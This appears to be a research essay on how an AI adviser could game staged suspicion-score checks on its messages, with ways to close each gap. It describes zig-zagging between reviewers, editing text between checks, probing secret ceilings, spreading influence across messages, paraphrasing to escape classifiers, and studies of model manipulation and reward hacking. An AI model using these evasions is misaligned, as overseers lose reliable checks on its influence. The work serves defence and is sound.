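Companies often split a review into stages. One reviewer might check whether a message is covert and another whether it is harmful. Cohen and colleagues show that successive tests can be easier to game than simultaneous ones, because a candidate who has passed one test no longer has to meet its requirements when taking the next.

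In their example, the candidate starts at (0, 0). The first test requires 4*x*₂ − 3*x*₁ ≥ 1 and the second requires *x*₁ ≥ 1. To pass both at once, she has to move to (1, 1), a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come one after the other, she can move 0.25 to (0, ¼) to pass the first, then 1 to (1, ¼) to pass the second. The total distance is 1.25, but she would fail the first test if she took it again from her final position. Their general formula gives a slightly shorter path of 1.24.

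They call this a *zig-zag strategy*. A saving of 12% may not sound like much, but there is no limit to how large it can get. Take the tests

*x*₁/*K* + *x*₂ ≥ 1 and *x*₁/*K* − *x*₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives *x*₁ ≥ *K*, so a candidate starting at (0, 0) must move a distance of at least *K* to pass both tests at once. If the tests are given in succession, the candidate can move to (0, 1) and then to (0, −1), a total distance of 3. With *K* = 300, the candidate must move 100 times as far to game simultaneous tests.

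The trick works because passing the two tests requires moving in nearly opposite directions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the advantage disappears under either of two conditions. One is that there are two tests on two features and the points that pass both form a wedge of at least 90°. The wedge is about 53° in the first example and narrows as *K* grows in the second. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) also finds no zig-zagging between two tests at 90° or more.

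The other condition is that every test is *monotone*, meaning that raising a feature can never turn a pass into a fail. Credit scores can violate this condition, since a card balance above zero can help but a balance close to the limit doesn't. The condition works for any number of tests and a large class of cost functions.

Ceilings on separate scores satisfy both conditions. If we subtract each score from 1, so that higher means more innocent, raising one number never makes the adviser fail a check. The boundaries also meet at right angles. An adviser that could adjust each score separately would therefore gain nothing from successive checks.

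### Why the text has to stay fixed

But an adviser changes its scores by editing words, and one edit can lower one score while raising another. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) uses a model that suits this better, a graph that links each set of features only to the sets someone can reach from it. Some combinations of scores may be unreachable because no message has them.

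Suppose a draft scores 0.8 on covertness and 0.5 on intent, and both ceilings are 0.6. Adding a statement that the message is designed to change the engineer's mind lowers covertness to 0.5 but raises intent to 0.8, because the aim is now explicit. A vaguer statement moves both scores partway. If the two scores always add to 1.3, at least one is 0.65 or more, so no version passes.

When the checks run one after another, the adviser can send the covertness reviewer a version of the message that includes the statement, then delete the statement before the message goes to the intent reviewer. Each reviewer approves the version they saw, and the engineer receives a message that scores 0.8 on covertness, even if neither reviewer makes a mistake.

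The defence is to judge one fixed version of the message on all the axes. Reviewers can work at different times if nobody can change the text between checks, any edit restarts every check, and the engineer receives exactly the version the reviewers approved.

Hiding the order of the checks is a weaker alternative. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* considers tests given in a random order that the candidate doesn't know. In the 1.25 example, a candidate who moves to (0, ¼) passes if the tests come in their original order but fails immediately if they are reversed. This makes zig-zagging risky but not impossible, and an adviser that is allowed to try again loses little by failing.

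Successive tests can still be useful for other reasons. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) studies people who take increasingly difficult tests with increasing rewards and choose at each stage between gaming the test and really improving. It looks for sequences of tests in which people do best in the long run by never gaming. A company could similarly give an adviser more important decisions only after it has done well on smaller ones, while still judging each message as a whole.

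### Leaving a margin for gaming

Finding the most accurate rule is computationally hard when people game it, even in simple cases. Cohen and colleagues therefore aim only to pass as many qualified candidates as possible without passing any unqualified ones.

If every candidate can move her features by at most τ in total, the best set of linear tests is the original set with every minimum raised by τ:

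*w*ᵢ · *x* ≥ *b*ᵢ + τ,

where each *w*ᵢ has length 1. The argument is short. An unqualified candidate starts below *b*ᵢ on at least one test. Moving by τ can raise her result on that test by at most τ, so she stays below *b*ᵢ + τ and fails. This is true whether the tests are simultaneous or successive.

The tests can't be any more lenient either. Some possible candidates narrowly fail one test and pass all the others, and a smaller margin on that test would let some of them through. This part of the proof assumes that no test is redundant.

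For an adviser with a gaming budget of 0.1, ceilings of 0.6 would therefore have to drop to 0.5. How much this margin affects honest messages depends on whether honest advisers also adjust. If they write what they would have written anyway, the margin rejects 52% of the possible score combinations that used to pass. If they use the same budget of 0.1 to get under the new ceilings, it rejects only about 3%. As before, these shares are only illustrative.

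The theorem counts qualified candidates after they have made whatever changes help them pass, so in effect it assumes that honest candidates game the tests as well as dishonest ones do. Even then, the tests reject qualified candidates who are slightly over several limits. A message with 0.6 on one axis and low scores elsewhere has to move by 0.1, but a message with 0.6 on all four axes has to move by √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, which is farther than it can move.

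Unequal budgets make this worse. Cohen and colleagues point out that qualified people with little ability to game may fail while others with more ability pass. A margin wide enough to stop a very skilled manipulator is therefore hardest on a plain-spoken adviser. Setting that margin also requires the company to know the adviser's budget, which would presumably be larger for a more capable adviser. With a budget of 0.6, the ceilings would fall to zero and almost nothing could pass.

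Cohen and colleagues also find that, once the margin is in place, successive tests admit more qualified candidates than simultaneous ones, since qualified candidates can zig-zag too. This is a poor reason to let an adviser revise its messages between checks, because the guarantee against unqualified candidates holds only if nobody exceeds the assumed budget, and zig-zagging also helps anyone who does.

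### Secret and random ceilings

Keeping thresholds secret may not prevent edge gaming. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* points out that people who don't know the rule will still try to game it by guessing what it is.

Training gives an adviser many chances to find a secret threshold. If each verdict shows whether a covertness score was above or below the ceiling, seven verdicts are enough to find the ceiling to within 0.01, because each one halves the remaining range. Real verdicts are noisier and combine several axes, but training can involve many thousands of them. Even if the adviser never works out the number, rewarding whatever passes will push its messages towards the ceiling. Keeping the ceiling secret is much more useful for an occasional audit whose results never affect training.

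Complete secrecy can also hurt honest advisers. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies what a decision-maker should tell people who don't know the rule but have beliefs about what it might be. Revealing some truthful information can make the decisions more accurate, even though it makes gaming easier, because it can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to pass too. A company might tell the adviser that hidden defaults and missing alternatives count heavily against a message, but not publish the exact ceilings. An honest adviser could then fix both problems without weakening its case much.

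Another option is to publish the rule but make it random. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) calls such a rule a "fractional" classifier, because anyone who knows it can predict only their probability of passing.

Suppose the company draws the covertness ceiling at random between 0.5 and 0.7 for each message. A score of 0.5 always passes, 0.6 passes half the time and 0.7 never passes. If the adviser's influence is proportional to its score, and a flagged message has no influence, then a score of 0.5 gives it an average influence of 0.5 and a score of 0.6 gives it 0.3, so it does best to settle at 0.5. In this case randomness works much like a margin of 0.1, except that honest messages with a score of 0.6 pass half the time instead of never.

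Random ceilings don't work if the adviser can resubmit messages. A message with a covertness of 0.65 has a 25% chance of passing on each attempt, and a 94% chance of passing at least once in ten. The company would have to use the same ceiling for every version of a message, or limit the number of attempts. Random ceilings can also pass one honest warning and block an identical one, which would be hard to explain to the engineer who should have received the blocked warning.

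### Influence spread over many messages

An adviser can stay well below every ceiling and still have a large effect if it sends enough messages. If it wants the engineer to abandon a backup system, it could mention a minor fault on Monday, praise the alternative on Wednesday, and suggest on Friday that other teams have already switched. Each message might score 0.3 on covertness when the ceiling is 0.6.

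The natural reply is a running total for each axis. The trouble with a simple total is that honest scores accumulate too. If the limit is 1, an adviser that scores 0.05 per message will exceed it on its twenty-first message. One way round this is to subtract an allowance each time:

*R*ₜ = max(0, *R*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − 0.2),

where *s*ₜ is the score of message *t* and the company flags the series if *R*ₜ is above 1. An adviser that scores 0.05 every time now stays at zero forever. One that scores 0.5 every time reaches 1.2 on its fourth message.

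But the allowance lets innocent messages offset suspicious ones, which is compensation across time instead of across axes. A message with a covertness of 0.59 raises the total to 0.39, and two messages with a covertness of 0 bring it back to zero. The adviser can therefore send a borderline message every third time without being caught by the total. Removing the credit for innocent messages and starting a new total for each decision would stop this, but it would also flag long honest discussions. An adviser could also begin influencing the overseer before anyone knows which decision is coming.

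Adding up the scores of individual messages can't help if each message looks innocent on its own. Five accurate messages might each describe a different fault of the backup system, while none describes its advantages. The selection is obvious only to someone who reads all five. For important decisions, the reviewer should probably judge the whole series as one document, including messages from other copies of the same adviser.

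### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Human institutions have long used thresholds, and some of this history is well documented. English ambulance services had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 to 2005, this target was part of a national system that rated each ambulance trust from zero to three stars. Newspapers published the results, and the chief executives of trusts with zero stars could lose their jobs.

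*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares England with the other UK countries, which had the same target but no star ratings. It also compares calls that counted towards the ratings with calls that didn't. The table gives the number of English trusts that reached 75% of calls within eight minutes, out of 32 in the first year and 31 afterwards.

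| Year | Category A calls | Less urgent calls (no eight-minute target) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 1 |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 1 |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 1 |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 1 |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 1 |

Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland stayed below 60% on category A calls. The pressure clearly changed what English trusts reported, almost exactly where the rule applied.

Some of the change was gaming. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, counted the calls at each response time. Without interference, the numbers should have declined fairly smoothly as the times got longer. In some trusts they spiked at eight minutes and dropped suddenly just after. Around a third of trusts had "corrected" times by hand, mainly because staff felt under pressure to record the right answer.

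The inspectorate estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. So most of the improvement in recorded times seems to have been real. London, for example, went from 40% to 75.1% after reorganizing its service. Bevan and Hamblin are more worried about gaming that the estimate doesn't cover. Each trust decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of calls placed there varied fivefold between trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to suit the response time, although the inspectorate found hard evidence only once. A later government audit found that six of the 31 trusts had not recorded response times accurately, and that some had reclassified calls after the event.

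The target also distorted honest work. Staff complained that reaching a patient in 8.01 minutes and saving them counted as a failure. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* reports that, to hit the target, trusts sent more vehicles than necessary and then had to stand some down. England has since replaced the eight-minute standard, which NHS Providers' *The ambulance service understanding the new standards* lists among the old ones.

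A company could borrow the inspectorate's test, which used the pattern of calls in the minute before the target to predict the number in the minute after it. The actual number was usually outside the expected range. Similarly, if an unusual number of messages score between 0.55 and 0.60 and very few score between 0.60 and 0.65, the adviser is probably writing them to score just under the ceiling. But clusters can have other causes. One trust had spikes at every minute because staff rounded the times, and an honest adviser that rewrites a slightly excessive warning will also produce scores just under the ceiling. The test could also miss an adviser whose training punished such clusters, because it might learn to spread its scores out.

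The comparison is limited because ambulance staff could change the record itself, which an adviser shouldn't be able to do if the company keeps the scores out of its reach. Reclassifying calls is a closer parallel, because it changes what the target measures without changing the service. We can't use the figure of a third of trusts to estimate how often AI systems would behave this way.

### Chicago pupils near the proficiency line

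Schools faced a similar threshold under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, a US law that held them responsible for their pupils' results. The law required 100% of pupils to be proficient by 2013–14, according to AEI's *Grading the No Child Left Behind waivers*. Before that deadline, a school gained when a pupil crossed the proficiency line but got no credit for progress that ended below it.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) examined test scores in Chicago's public schools after No Child Left Behind took effect in 2002 and after a similar local reform in 1996. Both reforms noticeably raised reading and maths scores among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not among the lowest-achieving pupils.

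The model of gaming with a limited budget would predict this. If the pass mark is 60 and extra teaching can add five points, a school gains by giving it to a pupil at 58, but not to one at 30, who would still fail, or one at 90, who would pass anyway. The teaching may be good, but the threshold affects who gets it.

An adviser might likewise tone down a message that scores 0.65 and leave one that scores 0.95 as it is, since the first needs only a small change and the second would lose most of its influence. But teachers have to divide a fixed number of hours among their pupils, while training can change all of an adviser's messages together. The adviser may therefore not neglect its highest-scoring messages as teachers neglect their weakest pupils. The Chicago study concerns proficiency lines on tests, and the ambulance study is mainly about one time limit. Neither shows whether gaming four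 ceilings at once would produce a cluster of messages just below all four.

C-SAIL, an education research centre, proposes replacing the single line with an index that has as many performance categories as possible and gives more weight to growth than to current level. A school would then gain from helping a pupil at 30 as well as one at 58. An adviser could likewise be rewarded for every reduction in a score, even below the ceiling, so that it has a reason to keep improving after it has passed. But if the company adds those rewards up across the axes, a large reduction in harm can once again offset a small increase in covertness, so the company would need to keep the ceilings as well.

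## How well each axis can be scored, and scores that move while the influence stays the same

A ceiling on covertness is only as reliable as the covertness score. A company would have to score real messages, and an adviser engaged in influence gaming would try to lower its scores without losing influence.

### Measuring incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The most formal method is the *causal influence diagram*, which is used to score incentive. Carroll and colleagues explain that its nodes stand for the system's choices, the parts of the world those choices affect, and what training rewards. For the engineer's adviser, arrows might run from the recommendation to her beliefs, then to her approval, and then to the reward. This path gives the adviser an incentive to change her beliefs.

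But the result depends on how the diagram is drawn. If it leaves out her beliefs and has an arrow straight from the recommendation to her approval, the analysis misses the incentive to change her beliefs. Carroll and colleagues warn that the right nodes and arrows are often ambiguous, and that a person's beliefs and preferences may not separate cleanly. In 2023 they knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to language models. A diagram also gives a yes or no for a whole training set-up, so it gives no basis for scoring two messages from the same adviser differently on incentive, such as 0.3 for message A and 0.7 for message C.

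Intent is harder to score. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a system intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to serve its objective better. Checking the last condition requires access to the system's objective and its model of the world. Both are usually implicit in a language model, and Carroll and colleagues could only point to interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, as a promising way to identify them.

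They also suggest changing the situation to see whether the system adapts, which requires no such access. For example, the company could tell the adviser that this engineer ignores deadlines and see whether it switches to flattery. The test takes many trials, though, and it scores an adviser rather than a single message. An adviser might also behave differently if it recognized the test.

Asking the engineer what she noticed can be an unreliable way to score covertness. She may be wrong about how the adviser works, and even its designers may not know. Asking can also bias her answer, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a system influenced them in a particular way. Carroll and colleagues consider using a person's understanding of the system as a proxy. That seems weak for a single message, since an engineer can understand language models very well and still miss a pre-ticked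 box.

Scoring harm requires a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of how things would have gone without the influence. The simplest baseline is the person's state beforehand, but then every change counts as harm, including learning something from the news. Other researchers try to estimate how people would have changed anyway. For a recommender system, they have to decide what its absence means, which could be random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform at all.

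The choice of baseline can easily decide the verdict. Suppose engineers approve a risky change 40% of the time with no message, 60% after reading the plain log, and 70% after reading the adviser's recommendation. The adviser has raised approval by 30 percentage points compared with no message, and by 10 compared with the plain log. Someone also has to judge whether the extra approvals are bad, because comparing approval rates can't show that.

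### Google DeepMind's experiments

The best recent data come from the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. The study had nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read *flip cards*, static cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five turns. In the *explicit-steering* condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the *non-explicit-steering* condition, it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation.

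Afterwards participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the finance experiments they could ask to see a professional adviser and invest a bonus in the mix of funds they had chosen. In the health experiments they could consult a health adviser and give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

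The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the side the model or cards favoured. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved at least halfway to the extreme. The table shows odds ratios relative to the flip cards, first for explicit steering and then for non-explicit steering. A ratio of 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high as with the cards. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes 1, the value for no difference.

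| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Petition or advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Differences in the baseline explain much of why the model looks most effective in finance and least effective in health, where non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. With explicit steering, 49% of eligible participants strengthened their belief in finance and 59% in health. With the cards alone, 17% did so in finance and 58% in health. Finance therefore has the highest ratio in the top row, even though the model strengthened the fewest beliefs there. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually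 convincing because they looked like reviews from focus groups. A company that set its limit at an odds ratio of 2 would fail this model in finance and pass it in health, but the model might have passed in finance too if the cards there had been better.

Results also varied by country on every outcome in every domain. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A limit that a company bases on results from British engineers may therefore be wrong for Indian engineers.

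### More manipulative tactics, similar success

Akbulut and colleagues measured process separately by counting replies that contained at least one of eight *manipulative cues*: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. They did this only for public policy, where they had checked how well the language model doing the counting performed. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it.

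More than three times as many replies contained cues with explicit steering as with non-explicit steering, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Beliefs flipped for about 49% of eligible participants with explicit steering, 46% with non-explicit steering and 31% with the cards. The extra cues may still have had an effect, since the data are compatible with a difference of up to 9 percentage points between the two steering conditions. In the other domains, explicit steering did significantly better on three of eight outcomes, all three of which were changes in belief.

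The association with belief change also varied by cue. Participants were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings, and less likely when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of tests. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly when participants were already resisting, in which case the appeal didn't cause the failure to persuade them.

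For a company with separate thresholds, a limit on cues is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on effect. An adviser could cut its cues from 30% of replies to 9% and still change nearly as many minds. An outcome threshold alone would miss failed manipulation, which still does process harm. It would also flag honest persuasion, because a change of belief doesn't show how the model produced it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

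The two thresholds also apply to different things. A reviewer can look for cues in one message before the engineer reads it, so a cue threshold can apply to each message. Nobody can calculate an odds ratio from one engineer's decision, so an outcome threshold has to apply to the adviser as a whole, using tests on many people.

The cue scores are also unreliable on hard cases. The judge model was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of hard cases, domain experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with ordinary raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. An adviser under pressure to stay just below a limit will produce mostly hard cases, so 57.3% is probably the more relevant accuracy figure.

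The rates also differed when a language model played the participant. Cues appeared in 64.5% of replies with explicit steering and 22.3% without it, more than twice the rates with real people.

### Two versions with the same effect and different scores

When a score falls, the company needs to know whether the influence changed or only the wording did. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in audits of recommender systems. A platform can often paraphrase a harmful post or give it a different caption or thumbnail. If a regulator's classifier gives one version a lower score, the platform can improve its audit result by showing that version, while its users see just as much harmful content.

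Burnat and Davidson group equivalent versions into classes. A metric is *manipulation invariant* if its value depends only on how much exposure each class gets, not on which versions the platform shows. A metric lacks this property if any two versions in the same class get different scores. For example, if two equivalent versions score 0.9 and 0.2, a platform can get either score by showing only that version.

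Their repair, the *semantic envelope*, gives every version the highest score in its class:

Env(*m*)(*v*) = max *m*(*u*), over all versions *u* in the same class as *v*.

Both versions now score 0.9, so switching gains nothing. This is the smallest change that works if the repaired score must be the same across a class and never lower than the original. Under those conditions, the first version must score at least 0.9, and so must the second.

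The envelope also limits how much harm a good result can hide. Let α be the lowest envelope score of any harmful class. If a share *H* of what the platform shows is harmful, that share alone contributes at least α*H* to the average envelope score *M*, so

*H* ≤ *M*/α.

With α = 0.85 and an average score of 0.20, at most 23.5% of versions can be harmful. But if the classifier gives a low score to every version in some harmful class, α might be 0.05. The limit is then 400%, which does not restrict the harmful share.

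The guarantee holds for any mixture of versions the platform chooses, provided the classes are right. If the classes may contain errors, the auditor has to add a bound on each version's error. An average error rate isn't enough, because the platform could show mainly the versions that the auditor got wrong.

Burnat and Davidson tested this on 500 synthetic catalogues in which every harmful item had a low-scoring twin. When the platform maximized its own benefit while keeping the average score within 0.20, all of its recommendations were harmful under the original metric and 11.6% were harmful under the envelope. Replacing each score with the class average instead of the maximum left 26.6% harmful. They built the weakness into the catalogues, so these figures show how the repair works but not how common the problem is.

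A company could apply the same idea to an adviser. Suppose message A, the hidden nudge, has another version that highlights the preferred option instead of ticking it. This version scores 0.5 on covertness but sways the engineer just as much. With the envelope, both versions score 0.9 and exceed a ceiling of 0.6.

The difficulty is deciding which messages are equivalent. Burnat and Davidson's auditor publishes a list of allowed changes, has people check whether pairs of versions still mean the same thing, and joins the approved pairs into classes. In a long chain of approved pairs, each change may look harmless while the first and last versions differ in meaning. A plain warning could end up in the same class as a frightening exaggeration and receive the exaggeration's score. Stricter matching avoids this but can leave a harmful version in a class of its own. In one of their examples, stricter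 matching reduced α from 0.85 to 0.10.

An adviser also writes new text all the time, but the guarantee covers only versions that the published rules anticipate. Equivalent meaning is the wrong test when a message's influence depends on order, emphasis or a ticked box. The company would need to group messages by their effect on people, which requires experiments like DeepMind's.

Those experiments also show why two conditions can be equivalent on one axis but not on another. The two steering conditions had similar effects on policy beliefs, so an outcome score should treat them as nearly the same, but a process score should separate them because using fewer manipulative tactics does less process harm. The difference in process scores would be gaming if the model had merely switched to tactics that the judge couldn't recognize.

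### What one bad measure does to each rule

Suppose a message deserves 0.9 on every axis, but the adviser has found a wording that lowers the intent score to 0.1 without changing the message's influence.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Any-breach, ceilings of 0.6 | flag |
| All-elements, thresholds of 0.6 | clear |
| Lexicographic, intent first, reference score 0.5 | clear |
| Lexicographic, covertness first, reference score 0.5 | flag |
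| Equal-weight mean, cut-off 0.5 | flag (0.70) |

The all-elements rule is again the easiest to escape, because one faked score is enough. If the adviser has a 50% chance of faking the intent score and a 10% chance of faking each of the others, independently, it escapes with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 64%. Under the any-breach rule, it has to fake all four scores, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1³, or 0.05%.

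The two lexicographic rows show why the first axis should be one that is hard to fake, which for now rules out intent.

The any-breach rule does well here because the other three ceilings still apply. It does much worse on message A, which breaches only the covertness ceiling. An adviser that can fake a low covertness score gets A through, because A is already below the other three ceilings. The protection therefore depends on manipulative messages breaching several ceilings, and a hidden nudge towards a reasonable option breaches only one.

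The semantic envelope would also help the all-elements rule. Suppose one version scores 0.8 on covertness and 0.5 on intent, and an equivalent version scores 0.5 on covertness and 0.8 on intent. Neither exceeds 0.6 on both axes, so both escape the rule. The envelope gives both versions 0.8 on each axis, so neither escapes because of these two axes.

### Influence that no axis scores

All of these rules base their verdict on scores, so they miss any influence that the scores leave out. For example, if the adviser splits a large change into small ones that don't need approval, the engineer never receives a message about it, so there is nothing to score.

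Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model what happens when an evaluation covers only *K* of the *N* dimensions of quality that matter. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all *N*. On each dimension *i*, the overseer cares with weight *w*ᵢ and the evaluation pays a reward *r*ᵢ if it covers that dimension. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

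λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ on scored dimensions, and

(1 − λ)*w*ᵢ on unscored ones,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour instead of the overseer's real goals. More effort always helps, but with diminishing returns.

Their first proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into an unscored dimension than would be ideal, and usually puts in less, so the overall result is worse than it could be. They prove this using the ratio of the agent's weight to the overseer's, which is 1 − λ on every unscored dimension and higher on every scored one, so the agent shifts effort towards the scored dimensions.

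For example, if two dimensions are equally important but only the first is scored, with *w* = *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the scored dimension and 20% on the other, when the ideal is 50% each. Similarly, an adviser might work hard at looking open and harmless on four axes and much less at avoiding influence that those axes don't measure.

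Wang and Huang describe their axioms as undeniable, but their proof also assumes that the agent maximizes a weighted sum and that effort on one dimension doesn't improve another. They accept that correlated dimensions would weaken the effect. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a set of ceilings, because that isn't a weighted sum. But ceilings on four axes give an adviser no more reason to behave well on a fifth than a weighted sum of the four would.

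The second proposition concerns agents with many tools. If pairs of tools interact, the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. When every pair adds one dimension, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

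They also claim that distortion therefore keeps getting worse, but their proof has a gap. It relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, which the first proposition doesn't establish, and in the square-root example distortion falls instead. With one scored dimension out of 100, each unscored dimension gets 97% of its ideal effort, compared with 40% with one out of two, because the scored dimension draws effort from 99 others instead of one. Distortion could still grow if training put a very large reward on the few dimensions it scored, so the claim may be true of real systems, but it needs that extra assumption.

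Wang and Huang separate these propositions from two conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent starts working to make itself harder to evaluate. An adviser might write recommendations too long and intricate for reviewers to score reliably. The second is that overseers may then be worse off with a more capable agent than with a less capable one, at least over some range. Both conjectures depend on an assumption that Wang and Huang call plausible, and they haven't proved that the benefits of degrading the evaluation come to outweigh the drawbacks as the first conjecture requires.

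Comparing decisions can reveal some of the influence that the axes miss. The company could give some engineers the adviser's recommendations and others only the logs, then compare which changes go through, including those that never reached an engineer for approval. A large difference would show that the adviser is affecting the outcome, even by a route that nobody thought to score, but not whether it does so through manipulation or good advice.

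## What happened when language models were trained against sums, groups and vetoes

Most of the evidence so far about gaming comes from theory and from human institutions such as ambulance services. Several teams have trained AI models with different ways of combining scores, which tests more directly whether the combining rule changes how a model games the scores. These experiments concern the quality of answers and images, not whether a model manipulates an overseer, so they can't show how many manipulative messages a rule would catch.

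*Rubric-based reinforcement learning* suits tasks that have no single right answer. A second model, the *judge*, checks each answer against a list of criteria (the *rubric*), such as whether the answer tells the user to seek urgent care. A formula combines the judge's verdicts into a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. High scores are good here, unlike high suspicion scores on the four axes.

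### Higher scores and worse answers

The usual formula is again a weighted sum. Each score *s*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and the formula divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights *w*ᵢ.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers used this sum to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical questions. They tested the model on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, and scored it in two ways. *Coverage* is its score on criteria specific to each question, which resemble the ones used in training. *Appropriateness* is its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

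Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that referrals should not be so wordy that they distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers then changed how the criteria were combined, using a method called ProRubric. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so each group works like an any-breach rule. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the answer fail the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. In a simpler version, the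 researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
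| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

The simpler version recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, or about a third. ProRubric did slightly better on both measures, but the model trained with it still finished 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. In a repeat of the training, ProRubric delayed the fall in appropriateness. After 50 of the 300 steps, appropriateness was 35.9 with the sum and 50.3 with ProRubric, but by the end both were much lower.

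A model twice the size showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness score was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. The same team ran both experiments, so this isn't an independent replication.

The fifth row of the table complicates the case for non-compensatory rules. In that test, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. A judge scoring this way can let strengths offset weaknesses, yet the method worked as well as ProRubric. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group also did about as well. The researchers therefore don't claim that requiring every criterion is best. Their results support the narrower claim that it is risky to score each criterion separately and add up the scores.

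### Why easy criteria stop earning much

When the reward is a sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount however hard that criterion is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much as the right decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, though the reminder is much easier to produce.

For the grouped version, let *q*ᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Group *k* has the total weight *W*ₖ of its criteria, and its verdict is

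*G*ₖ = ∏ *q*ᵢ, over all criteria *i* in group *k*.

The reward is then

*R* = Σ *W*ₖ*G*ₖ / Σ *W*ₖ.

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model complies with criterion *i*. If these probabilities are independent, the gain in expected reward from raising *p*ᵢ is

∂E[*R*]/∂*p*ᵢ = (*W*ₖ / Σ *W*) × ∏ *p*ⱼ, over the other criteria *j* in the same group.

Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three. In one group, the model makes the key decision correctly 20% of the time and meets each of two easy criteria 90% of the time. Under the sum, the derivative is 1/6, or about 0.17, for every criterion. With groups, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09 for an easy criterion and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 for the key decision. The derivative for the key decision is therefore 4.5 times that for an easy criterion, even though their weights are still equal.

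A drawback of the formula is that improving the key decision also earns almost nothing if the model rarely meets the other criteria in the group.

### Testing a reward before training

The researchers also found a way to predict some of this gaming with little compute. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
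|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
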